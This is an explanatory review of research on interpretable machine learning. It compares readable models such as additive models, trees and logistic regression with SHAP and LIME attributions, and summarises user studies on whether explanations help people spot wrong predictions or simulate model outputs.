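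Günther and colleagues ask how much a set of scores narrows down the models that could have produced it. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the models that fit the prediction alone. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, even with exact scores. With continuous inputs, the scores for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can put those people in tiny leaves and give everyone else almost any output.

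SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data. The proof uses at least 2ᴷ data points for trees K tests deep, which is only 64 for a tree six tests deep. But 500 such trees can add up to a single tree with as many as 3,000 tests on a path, and no dataset has 2³⁰⁰⁰ rows. The guarantee therefore has little practical value for a typical boosted ensemble.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply more information with each explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or evidence that the explanation changes little for similar people. They doubt that current methods for explaining single predictions satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

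### The additive-model test and its dilemma

The proof by Günther and colleagues also covers additive models whose curves can have any number of steps. If the program breaks the correlations, each SHAP score for these models is the height of that input's curve above or below its average. But the scores for one applicant give only one point on each curve. Scores for many applicants trace the whole curve, as in the plots of Lundberg and colleagues, and such a plot would immediately distinguish model A from model B.

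Defenders of attributions can therefore reply that SHAP summarizes a model accurately when the model's interactions are weak and the analyst looks at many cases. Suppose predicted risks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and interactions account for 1% of their variance. The interactions then move a typical prediction by about one point, which SHAP divides among the inputs, and few doctors would care about an error of that size.

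An analyst can test this reply using Enouen and Liu's theorem that SHAP is sufficient only for models without interactions. The analyst trains an additive model on the same data as the black box, or on the black box's predictions. If the additive model matches the black box, the analyst can generally trust SHAP on that dataset.

Two of their examples use tabular data:

| Task and measure | Neural network | Curves only | Additive model with joint terms |
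|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, variance left unexplained | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Type of forest, cases classified correctly | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |

Curves alone fail the test on both datasets. In the rental data, the effect of the hour depends on the type of day. In the forest data, altitude and soil type carry much of the same information, because some soils occur only at high or low altitudes. The gap is much larger for bird photographs, where a neural network identified 65.0% of species correctly and an additive version of it only 33.2%.

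If even a well-trained additive model can't match the black box's accuracy, the black box must be using interactions. Matching accuracy is weaker evidence, because two equally accurate models can work differently. For example, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of cases. Equal accuracy shows that interactions aren't needed to predict the data that well, but the black box may still have learned some. Training the additive model on the black box's predictions tests more directly whether it did.

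Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because Enouen and Liu's theory uses the version of SHAP that keeps correlations. The model f = x₁ passes their test perfectly because it is already additive, yet this version gives the unused x₂ a score of 0.2. Enouen and Liu also prove that, with correlated inputs, some additive models still contain interactions of the redundant kind, which SHAP can't separate. An analyst who wants scores faithful to the model should break the correlations even if the model passes the test.

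The test also creates a dilemma for people who want to keep the black box. If an additive model is equally accurate, the organization could use it instead and read its curves directly, as Rudin would recommend. If no additive model is as accurate, the black box is worth having, but its advantage comes from the interactions that SHAP scores blur. Scores for pairs of inputs don't solve this problem, because they fully describe a model only if it has no interactions among three or more inputs, and an additive model with pair surfaces could represent such a model too. Enouen and Liu conclude from the rental data that training readable models is better than explaining black boxes, especially when both are equally accurate.

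Not everyone with a black box can replace it, though. An auditor examining another company's model has to explain that model, and can fit an additive model to its predictions to check whether SHAP scores will be adequate. Some uses also require very little of the scores. For example, the hospital team that swapped the labels of two operating rooms only needed a score to jump when the data changed.

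### Equally accurate curves that disagree

Replacing the black box with an additive model removes the question of faithfulness, but the curves can still give a false picture of the world. If two inputs always have the same value, these four models make identical predictions:

- 3x₁
- 3x₂
- 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂
- 5x₁ − 2x₂

Each formula explains its own model exactly, but depending on the formula, a reader would conclude that x₂ has no effect, raises the outcome, or lowers it. The data can't determine which conclusion is right, so the answer depends on the fitting program. Inputs that are similar but not identical cause a milder version of the same problem.

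*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of fitting additive models without pairwise interactions on ten classification datasets. The four best methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, about the same as boosted trees with interactions (0.866) and slightly better than a random forest (0.855). But their curves often differed. On the Broward County reoffending data, one model showed no effect of race and another showed a strong one, although their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743. The models also differed in whether they linked a longer stay in custody to a higher risk.

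The model that showed no effect of race was a variant of the EBM that always improves the curve of whichever input reduces the error most. This concentrates the effects in a few strong inputs, and the effect of a weaker input that correlates with them can be attributed to them instead. A standard EBM takes the inputs in turn, so it tends to spread the effects more widely, and it did show an effect of race. Leaving out an input makes a model shorter but can hide a problem that the longer model would reveal. For example, an auditor who read only the first model could wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial pattern.

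It can also make predictions worse for small groups. On census data about income, the concentrated model's prediction loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". The differences were similar in the reoffending data, but some of those groups had only 11 or 31 members, too few for a reliable comparison.

The kind of curve a method tends to fit also matters. In a dataset on deaths in intensive care, the preparers had replaced missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Doctors usually skipped this measurement in healthier patients, so the true risk drops sharply at that value. The EBM showed the drop, but a model made of smooth curves couldn't. It spread the drop over values from 300 to 600 and so underestimated the risk of patients in that range whose lungs doctors had measured.

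For blood pressure, the EBM's curve rises overall but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think the dips are probably real, because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they replaced the recorded deaths with outcomes simulated from a smooth curve, the EBM's curve still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. So the fitting method can produce at least some of these features, and a doctor can't tell which ones by looking at the graph.

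Even if the dips are real, readers could misinterpret them in the same way as the asthma term. If Chang and colleagues are right, treatment lowers the risk just above a blood pressure of 175, but the curve seems to show that the slightly higher pressure is itself safer.

Chang and colleagues observe that studies in medicine, ecology and other fields have used additive models to discover patterns, mostly with smooth curves and without trying another fitting method. They ask how many of those patterns would still appear with a different fitting method.

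### Model scores presented as facts about the world

Researchers often treat attribution scores, which only describe a model's predictions, as evidence about how the inputs relate to the real outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) found this mistake in 42.5% of 181 business research papers that relied on SHAP or LIME. For example, some took SHAP scores as a measure of which smartphone features customers prefer. People and a language model both classified the papers, and the reviewers resolved the disagreements.

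The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. Wang and colleagues excluded readable models from their review, so it doesn't show how often researchers misread coefficients or curves in the same way.

They also tested how inaccurate such readings can be. They created 81 datasets from known equations, trained the most accurate model they could find for each, and checked whether its scores showed the right direction of each input's effect and whether they matched a ranking of the inputs based on the true equation. SHAP and LIME did well on average. But on some datasets, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true one, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time. Correlation among the inputs was the main data characteristic that made the results worse.

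High accuracy did not guarantee a correct reading. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of each other and ranked the inputs in each model by SHAP score. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, which affects both black boxes and additive models. Averaging SHAP scores over the ten models made the directions of the inputs' effects somewhat more reliable, but serious errors remained.

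SHAP's ranking of the inputs was usually closer to the truth when the ten models ranked them similarly. The correlation between the models' agreement with each other and SHAP's agreement with the truth was 0.79 for rankings, but only 0.33 for the direction of effects. A researcher who finds that ten models agree on the most important inputs therefore has some reason to trust the ranking, but much less reason to trust the scores on whether each input raises or lowers the outcome.

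## Whether people notice a wrong prediction

People who rely on a model usually have to decide whether to believe a single prediction. The most thorough test of whether a readable formula helps them decide is the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in its final form in 2021. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before each one. In three of the four, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who could not, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

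### How the apartment experiments worked

The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the square footage and the distance from the subway. Chance decided which of four versions of the model a person got:

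| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model with two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Model with all eight inputs | Group 3 | Group 4 |

A fifth group had no model.

A model with eight inputs normally makes different predictions from a model with two, and people might follow one more closely just because it is more accurate. To prevent this, the researchers fitted the two-input formula first and kept its coefficients when they added the other six inputs. They also rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. Since the four groups saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, any difference in their behavior had to come from how the model looked.

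As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained to the participants, the two-input model works like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula predicts a price of $816,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom. With three bathrooms in the same space, the prediction rises by $700,000 to $1,516,000, although the extra bathrooms leave less room to live in. The formula makes this mistake because apartments with more bathrooms are usually better in other ways too, and because it ignores the number of bedrooms.

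The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so nobody knows what it would sell for, but a real apartment in the study gives some idea. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. The formula gives $1,190,000 for it.

Participants first practiced on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, made their own estimate of the price and then learned the actual price. They were then tested on twelve new apartments. The two unusual ones came last because people tend to trust a model less after they see it fail. For each apartment in the test, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

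### The first two experiments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, these were the average results:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
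| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it did not help them price apartments. People priced apartments much better with any version of the model than with none. They would have done even better by accepting the model's price, since its average error on these apartments was only about $180,000.

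The model priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million, and the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. Judging from the published test statistics, the estimates of people who could see the coefficients were on average about $37,000 closer to the model's price than those of people who could not. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but it is small for an apartment at this price.

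The measure is also crude because it ignores whether people went above or below the model's price. Someone who priced the apartment at $1.8 million counted as correcting the model just as much as someone who said $1.2 million. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's price. But measured against the actual sale price, people who could see the model's coefficients made larger errors than people for whom the model's coefficients were hidden. People with hidden coefficients probably did worse than people without a model, since having a model made people less accurate on this apartment overall.

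People with hidden coefficients do not seem to have been more suspicious of the model in general. The table shows that, compared with people who saw the coefficients, they stayed slightly closer to the model's price on ordinary apartments, where it was usually right, and further from it when it was badly wrong.

The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people from elsewhere. The researchers divided all the prices by ten, which brought them close to the national median, and recruited 750 new participants. As before, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment and made larger errors on the two-bathroom one.

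### Estimating first, and a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's price for each one and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

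For example, someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. On this measure, people who saw the two-input formula relied on the model about as much as people who saw the eight-input black box. Labeling the black box's predictions "Human Expert" for another group made no significant difference either.

This time, people who could see the coefficients corrected the unusual prices about as well as everyone else, and better than those who could see them in the first two experiments. This suggests that making an estimate first protects people from the model's mistakes. But that comparison is between separate experiments, which differed in more than the order of the steps. In this one, participants also had only three practice apartments, without a model, and did not have to guess the model's prediction.

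The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested a warning. Everyone used the two-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. For the unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a red message that pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The researchers also added a smaller invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

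| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, seeing the coefficients raised the average estimate by about $110,000 for both apartments. With a warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to $50,000 for the smaller one, which could be due to chance. This time the researchers counted only estimates below the model's price as corrections, so this experiment is better evidence than the first two.

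Even the groups that saw the warning were still inaccurate, valuing the larger apartment at $1.27 million on average, almost twice what the real two-bathroom apartment sold for. The model's price probably raised everyone's estimates, whether or not they could see how the model had calculated it.

### Is information overload the reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people with visible coefficients overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because they had too much to look at. They distinguish this visual overload from the strain of holding many numbers in mind. In the first two experiments, people could also see their own guess of the model's price while making their final estimate, which may have added to the effect. People who knew the two-input formula guessed that price well, so for the unusual apartments they had a high number in front of them. But the effect remained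 in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so seeing the guess can't be the whole explanation.

The warning about the bathrooms helped people with visible coefficients more than people with hidden ones. This fits the overload theory, because the warning should help the first group more if they had overlooked the bathrooms more often. For the larger apartment, it lowered their average estimate by $160,000, compared with $50,000 for people with hidden coefficients.

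The researchers also point out that people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. In the first experiment, however, their pricing error was at most $16,000 larger than that of any other group with a model, or about 1% of the average price. They may also have had reason to distrust the model, because its coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative, which makes statistical sense alongside the other inputs but looks like a mistake.

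A more direct check gives less support to the theory that a crowded screen makes odd apartments harder to notice. If the theory is right, showing people the coefficients should do more harm when there are eight than when there are two. In the first three experiments, the researchers' own tests for the three-bathroom apartment found no significant sign of this (p = 0.07, 0.13 and 0.55).

The data also fit another explanation, that people learned the formula and came to believe it. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-input formula for earlier apartments made first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the value of a bathroom and of a square foot. This knowledge is useful for ordinary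 apartments, but someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may notice all three bathrooms and still find a price of $1.5 million reasonable.

This would also explain the third experiment, in which people made their first estimates before seeing any formula. It explains the fourth less well, because people who believed the $350,000 price should have given higher estimates than the others even after a warning, but they did not do so for the larger apartment. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so they can't tell whether people missed the bathrooms or saw them and accepted the price.

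How software should be designed depends on why people miss wrong predictions. If they overlook odd cases, a program can flag those cases. It can also hide the coefficients until the user asks for them, which the researchers suggest but have not tested. If people have instead learned a wrong coefficient, hiding it when they make a decision comes too late.

### How far the apartment results apply

The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on the task, and a property appraiser might have noticed that the model overvalued the third bathroom. The model was also linear. An additive model could give the third bathroom a smaller value than the first, and a pair surface could take the number of bedrooms into account, so a better model that was still readable might not have made this mistake. All the evidence on large errors comes from three unusual apartments that share the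 same flaw.

People could find this flaw without any explanation, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were on the screen. Psychologists call a similar situation the "broken leg problem". A model may accurately predict whether someone will go to the movies this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. Explanations may be more useful when the error is harder to see, for example when a hospital's software has misread a lab value that the prediction depends on.

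The study also compared the visible formula with a bare prediction, but hardly anyone in the dispute over readable models recommends a black box with no explanation. Defenders of ensembles would add SHAP scores, which might distract people as much as coefficients do. For a linear model, the two look alike. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, the SHAP score for the three-bathroom apartment's bathrooms would be 1.5 × $350,000, or $525,000. Such a large number might alert people to the problem or reassure them that the high price has a reason. The apartment study can't show which, so it gives no grounds for preferring an explained ensemble to a readable model.

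### SHAP scores and false alarms

Banks and hospitals often use models to raise alerts, which a person then has to confirm or dismiss. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP scores help with this task. The study used a random forest that predicted from five facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. 102 undergraduates from a machine learning course judged whether the forest was right about ten people it had classified as high earners. They judged each case twice, first with the five facts and the forest's confidence score, and then with SHAP scores as well.

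Students were right 59% of the time without SHAP scores and 61% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test showed that it was reliably smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence of little or no benefit than a nonsignificant result alone. But students who had just answered a question may have been reluctant to change their answer, which would make any benefit look smaller.

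A second experiment avoided this problem. Each of 57 participants, mostly graduate students in computer science or data science, judged one set of cases with SHAP scores and a different set without them. The forest now used 13 inputs to predict whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. Again the scores made no significant difference, but the experiment was so small that its margin of error ranges from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

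The participants did pay attention to the scores. In one case, SHAP gave a large score to the pupil's number of absences. Of the 29 people who saw the scores, 11 mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. In the first experiment, students wrote that they had treated a plausible explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct. When an explanation seemed odd, they mentally adjusted the confidence score. So the explanations changed what people thought about but apparently didn't make their judgments more accurate.

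One reason may be that a wrong prediction can have a sensible explanation. Suppose a forest classifies someone as a high earner because they are 50 and have a doctorate, but they work part time. The SHAP scores for age and education would look convincing, and a student who relied on them would accept the mistake. The curves of an additive model would have the same problem.

### An audit with fraud analysts

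In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown inputs, for instance in whether they preserve correlations between inputs. The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on risk and income, one containing real card payments from a fraud-detection system. Most participants knew machine learning well, but only five were professional fraud analysts.

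For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, the raw data and usually a bar chart of the four largest SHAP scores, with a short text describing those scores. For some cases, they saw no explanation, which gave the researchers a baseline. They then decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher, and all these differences could be due to chance. But the results don't rule out a useful benefit. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, the margin of error for their accuracy with the best-performing version, which ignores all correlations, runs from about 66% to 80%.

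The version that keeps correlations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but barely changed accuracy. Two other versions raised confidence nearly as much, and one had almost no effect on it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system more than its performance justifies. A fraud analyst who feels more confident in a wrong decision is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

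The model's error mattered far more than the explanation. The further the model's score was from the truth, the more often people decided wrongly. They may have been following the score, or the cases with the largest model errors may have been hard for people too. Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants, but there were only five of them, too few to conclude much about experts in general.

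The long dispute among theorists over correlations therefore made little visible difference to people's decisions. The study used logistic regression and boosted trees, but it does not report whether people made better decisions with one of them. That comparison would not test a readable model anyway, because participants saw the same kind of SHAP chart for both and never saw the regression's formula.

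### The missing comparison

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) is the study that comes closest to comparing readable models with attributions. In it, 796 Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two models would more accurately predict the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. The right answer was the model trained on New York listings, and the other model was trained on Los Angeles listings.

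Workers saw bar charts of the inputs that mattered most to each model. For some workers, the bars came from one of two kinds of linear regression, ridge or lasso, and described the model itself. For others, they were SHAP scores for a black box. A last group saw random numbers as a placebo. The data also came in two versions, one with 19 numerical inputs and one with eight more, most of them yes-or-no inputs. These are the shares of correct answers:

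| Source of the bars | 19 inputs | 27 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The random bars did surprisingly well with 27 inputs. The charts also showed each model's error on the listing, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that people simply chose the model with the smaller error. That would have given the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 inputs and in five of the ten with 19. Compared with the random bars, SHAP raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points with 27 inputs, while ridge regression lowered it. With 19 inputs, people did slightly better with ridge regression than with SHAP.

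So neither kind of explanation was better in general. The workers were choosing between models, which is a different task from noticing that one prediction is wrong. Every explanation was a bar chart, so they never saw a formula they could use to calculate a price. Their answers depended more on which listing they saw than on almost anything else in the experiment. This is another reason to be cautious about the apartment study, where the results for large errors depend on so few apartments.

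No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 directly compares readable models with attributions on how well people spot wrong predictions, and no known study replicates the apartment study, although medical or psychological journals may contain such work. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists three tasks in which people followed an AI's wrong advice 72%, 73% and 85% of the time. These figures don't show whether a different explanation would have helped. Baer and colleagues describe the evidence from user studies as mixed, and they cite some studies in which explanations made people less likely to rely too much on an AI.

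A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could train an EBM and a boosted ensemble on the same loan data and pick applicants for whom the two models make nearly the same prediction, including some for whom both are badly wrong. Each loan officer would see the prediction with the EBM's curves, with SHAP scores for the ensemble, or with no explanation. The researchers would need to count how often each group rejects correct predictions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise an explanation that makes people doubt every prediction would look like a success.

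## Whether people can predict what the model will do

People are not consistently better at predicting the output of readable models. In the apartment-price experiments, people predicted the two-input model much better when they could see its formula. But people who work in schools and real estate predicted a random forest about as well as a decision tree or a linear formula. Many AI specialists also could not work out how much a small change would move the output of a two-input logistic regression.

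### Why researchers use simulation, and what it leaves out

Simulation is easy to score because the right answer is whatever the model outputs. Besides forward simulation, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes counterfactual simulation, in which a person works out how a change to an input would change the output. A loan officer has to do this when advising a rejected applicant.

According to Baer and colleagues, forward simulation can measure understanding because people who know nothing about the subject must have learned something about a model's rule if they predict its decisions better than chance. They treat better-than-chance prediction as a minimum requirement for an explanation, and warn that success may not carry over to decisions that people make with an AI's help. A person can predict a model perfectly and still accept its mistakes, such as the absurd price of the three-bathroom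 apartment.

Simulation scores can also overstate what people have learned about the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, an expert who always knows the true answer will correctly predict its output 90% of the time without knowing anything about the model. An explanation can also reveal the output, since a person who sees the baseline and all the SHAP scores for a case can add them up to get it.

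### Predicting a random forest

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, ran two studies with 168 people each. The first group worked in schools and used models that predict which Portuguese pupils will fail. The second worked in real estate and used models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000. There were four systems:

- a random forest with no further explanation
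- the same forest with SHAP scores
- a linear regression, with its formula and the cutoff between the two classes
- a decision tree, with its diagram

Each person used one version of the forest and one readable model. For each model, they predicted the output for one pupil or house, then named the input that most affected its output overall.

On average, people did about equally well with readable models and black boxes. The difference was not statistically significant for predicting the output (p = 0.30 in both studies) or for naming the top input (p = 0.09 and 0.11). But results varied by system. In the housing study, people predicted the forest best when they had SHAP scores, and they predicted the tree significantly better than the linear formula or the forest without SHAP. In the education study, they did best with the forest without SHAP, although none of the other systems differed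 significantly from the tree.

People in both studies found the readable models more confusing. In the education study, 41 of the 77 people who used the linear formula gave it a high confusion rating, compared with 14 of the 69 who used the forest without SHAP. Confused people also made worse predictions, except those who used the forest without SHAP. Bell and colleagues blame information overload, but people who struggled with the whole survey might have both reported more confusion and made more mistakes.

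Every group also saw a list of the inputs, shaded by their overall importance to the model, so even the group given the forest without SHAP had some explanation. A teacher who learns that the first-year grade matters most will expect a pupil with a poor grade to fail, and would often be right about what any reasonably accurate model predicts. This may be why seeing the formula or the tree helped so little. The studies did not include an additive model, so they don't show whether its curves would have helped.

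### Misreading the root of a tree

The shaded list already showed which input mattered most, so the second task mainly tested whether the extra information misled people. In the housing study, the tree diagram apparently did. These are the inputs people chose:

| System | Living area | Area above ground | House grade | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 30 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 5 | 3 | 71 | 5 |
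| Forest without SHAP | 12 | 2 | 45 | 13 |
| Forest with SHAP | 9 | 0 | 75 | 4 |

At most 30 of the 76 people who used the tree were right. Bell and colleagues report that people tended to choose either the input at the root, where the tree makes its first test, or one near the bottom.

The input tested at the root of a tree is not always the most important one. Suppose a tree first tests living area, which removes 30% of the original error. It then tests house grade in both branches, and each of these tests removes another 20% of the original error. House grade removes 40% in total, so it matters more than living area.

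This mistake hardly appears in the education study, where 65 of the 83 people who used the tree chose the first-year grade, the most common answer for every system. Some of the confusion also came from the question, which showed people a particular pupil or house but asked about the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered about that particular case instead.

Following a path through a tree may be easier than judging which input matters most. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about trees and rule lists, such as how a model would classify a certain patient. A majority answered every question correctly, and 91% were right on one of the tree questions.

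### The accuracy of the models in these studies

Bell and colleagues also compared the accuracy of a wider set of models. They assumed that a school could tutor a quarter of its pupils and that tax assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses. They therefore measured precision in the top quarter as well as overall accuracy:

| Model | Education: accuracy | Education: precision in top quarter | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision in top quarter |
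|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Extra trees (a variant of the forest) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression (ridge or lasso) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Baseline that ignores the inputs | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

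XGBoost's precision on housing was seven percentage points higher than that of the best readable model, but its top quarter included only slightly more of the expensive houses (77%, compared with 74% for logistic regression). About a quarter of all houses were expensive, so the share of expensive houses found would nearly equal the precision if the list contained exactly a quarter of the houses. XGBoost's precision was much higher than 77%, which suggests that the calculation counted fewer houses for XGBoost.

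Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. But no participant tried to predict what XGBoost would do. The black box they saw was the random forest, and its precision only matched that of the best readable model in the survey. That model was linear regression in the education study and the tree in the housing study.

### Polynomials and bird species

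A study by Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, gives a readable model a small advantage. Their model is a polynomial, and the version they tested on people has terms for single inputs and for pairs:

P(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ√(xᵢxⱼ)

The square root keeps the pair terms on about the same scale as the others. With 278 inputs, there are 38,503 pairs, so the program learns a limited number of weighted sums and squares them instead of learning a separate weight for each pair. For example, (2a + 3b)² = 4a² + 12ab + 9b², so the weights 2 and 3 also determine the weight of the pair ab, which is 12. A reader can still calculate the weight of any pair from these sums.

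The researchers tested the model on photographs of birds. A neural network turned each photograph into 278 attributes, such as the shape of the beak, and the polynomial used these to identify the species. They compared the polynomial with a linear model and with neural networks explained by LIME or SHAP.

Each experiment had 150 participants from Mechanical Turk and went like this:

1. Participants studied eight photographs with explanations, four for each of two species. Each explanation listed the attributes that contributed most to the model's prediction.
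2. They then saw only the explanations for five new birds and guessed which species the model had predicted.
3. The researchers dropped everyone who got the first bird wrong and scored the rest on the other four.

With seven terms per explanation, people guessed correctly 71% of the time for the polynomial, 67% for the linear model and 65% for the neural network with LIME. Random guessing would give 50%. The polynomial's lead over LIME is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the linear model is less certain (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test).

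About three of the polynomial's seven terms were pairs of attributes, so its explanations mentioned more attributes than LIME's. To check whether this was why people predicted better with the polynomial, Dubey and colleagues varied the number of terms for both methods. People did best with seven terms in each case and worse with more, so longer LIME explanations would not have eliminated the difference.

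The participants never read the whole polynomial. Dubey and colleagues found that the model needed about 6% of the possible pairs, or some 2,300, for competitive accuracy. The participants also didn't have to work out a prediction from a bird's attributes, because the explanation had already picked out the ones that mattered. The study therefore shows that a short extract from this polynomial indicated the model's answer slightly more clearly than LIME did.

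### Why logistic regression is hard to predict

Even two terms can be too many for people to work with if the arithmetic is hard, though seven may be manageable in a list. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase. Participants saw the coefficients of small logistic regressions, an example input and the model's output. They then had to say whether changing one input would raise or lower the output, and by roughly how much.

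The link function makes the second question hard, because it turns the model's log-odds into a probability. Suppose one more late payment adds 1.61 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by 5. For an applicant with a 10% risk, the calculation is:

1. Convert the probability to odds: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
2. Multiply by 5: 0.556.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357.

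The risk rises by about 26 percentage points. For an applicant who starts at 25%, the same steps give 62.5%, a rise of 37.5 points. If the lender rejects everyone above 50%, only the second applicant is rejected because of the late payment, although the model uses the same coefficient for both.

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped link function with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

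p = ½ + s / 5.2

Here s is the sum of the log-odds from the original model, so nobody has to train the model again. One more late payment now adds 1.61 / 5.2, or 31 percentage points, unless the result reaches a limit:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, before | 10% | 25% |
| Logistic model, after | 36% | 63% |
| Straight-line version, before | 8% | 29% |
| Straight-line version, after | 39% | 60% |

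Participants saw both versions of each model side by side, without being told what they were. When asked about the size of the change, few people answered correctly for the logistic model, and the most common answer was "don't know". Most answers about the straight-line version were correct, and success rates differed by 23 to 50 percentage points. The difference was only 3 to 16 points for the direction of the change, because the sign of the coefficient shows the direction in both versions. Most people still found neither version easier to use, while thirteen preferred the straight line and one preferred the logistic model.

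The straight line barely changes how well a model ranks people, lowering the AUC of additive models by about 0.003 across several credit and bankruptcy datasets. But it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On data from the lender Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions from two straight-line models became exactly 0 or 1. A hospital could hardly use such a model to predict pneumonia deaths, because many patients with different low risks would get a predicted risk of 0.

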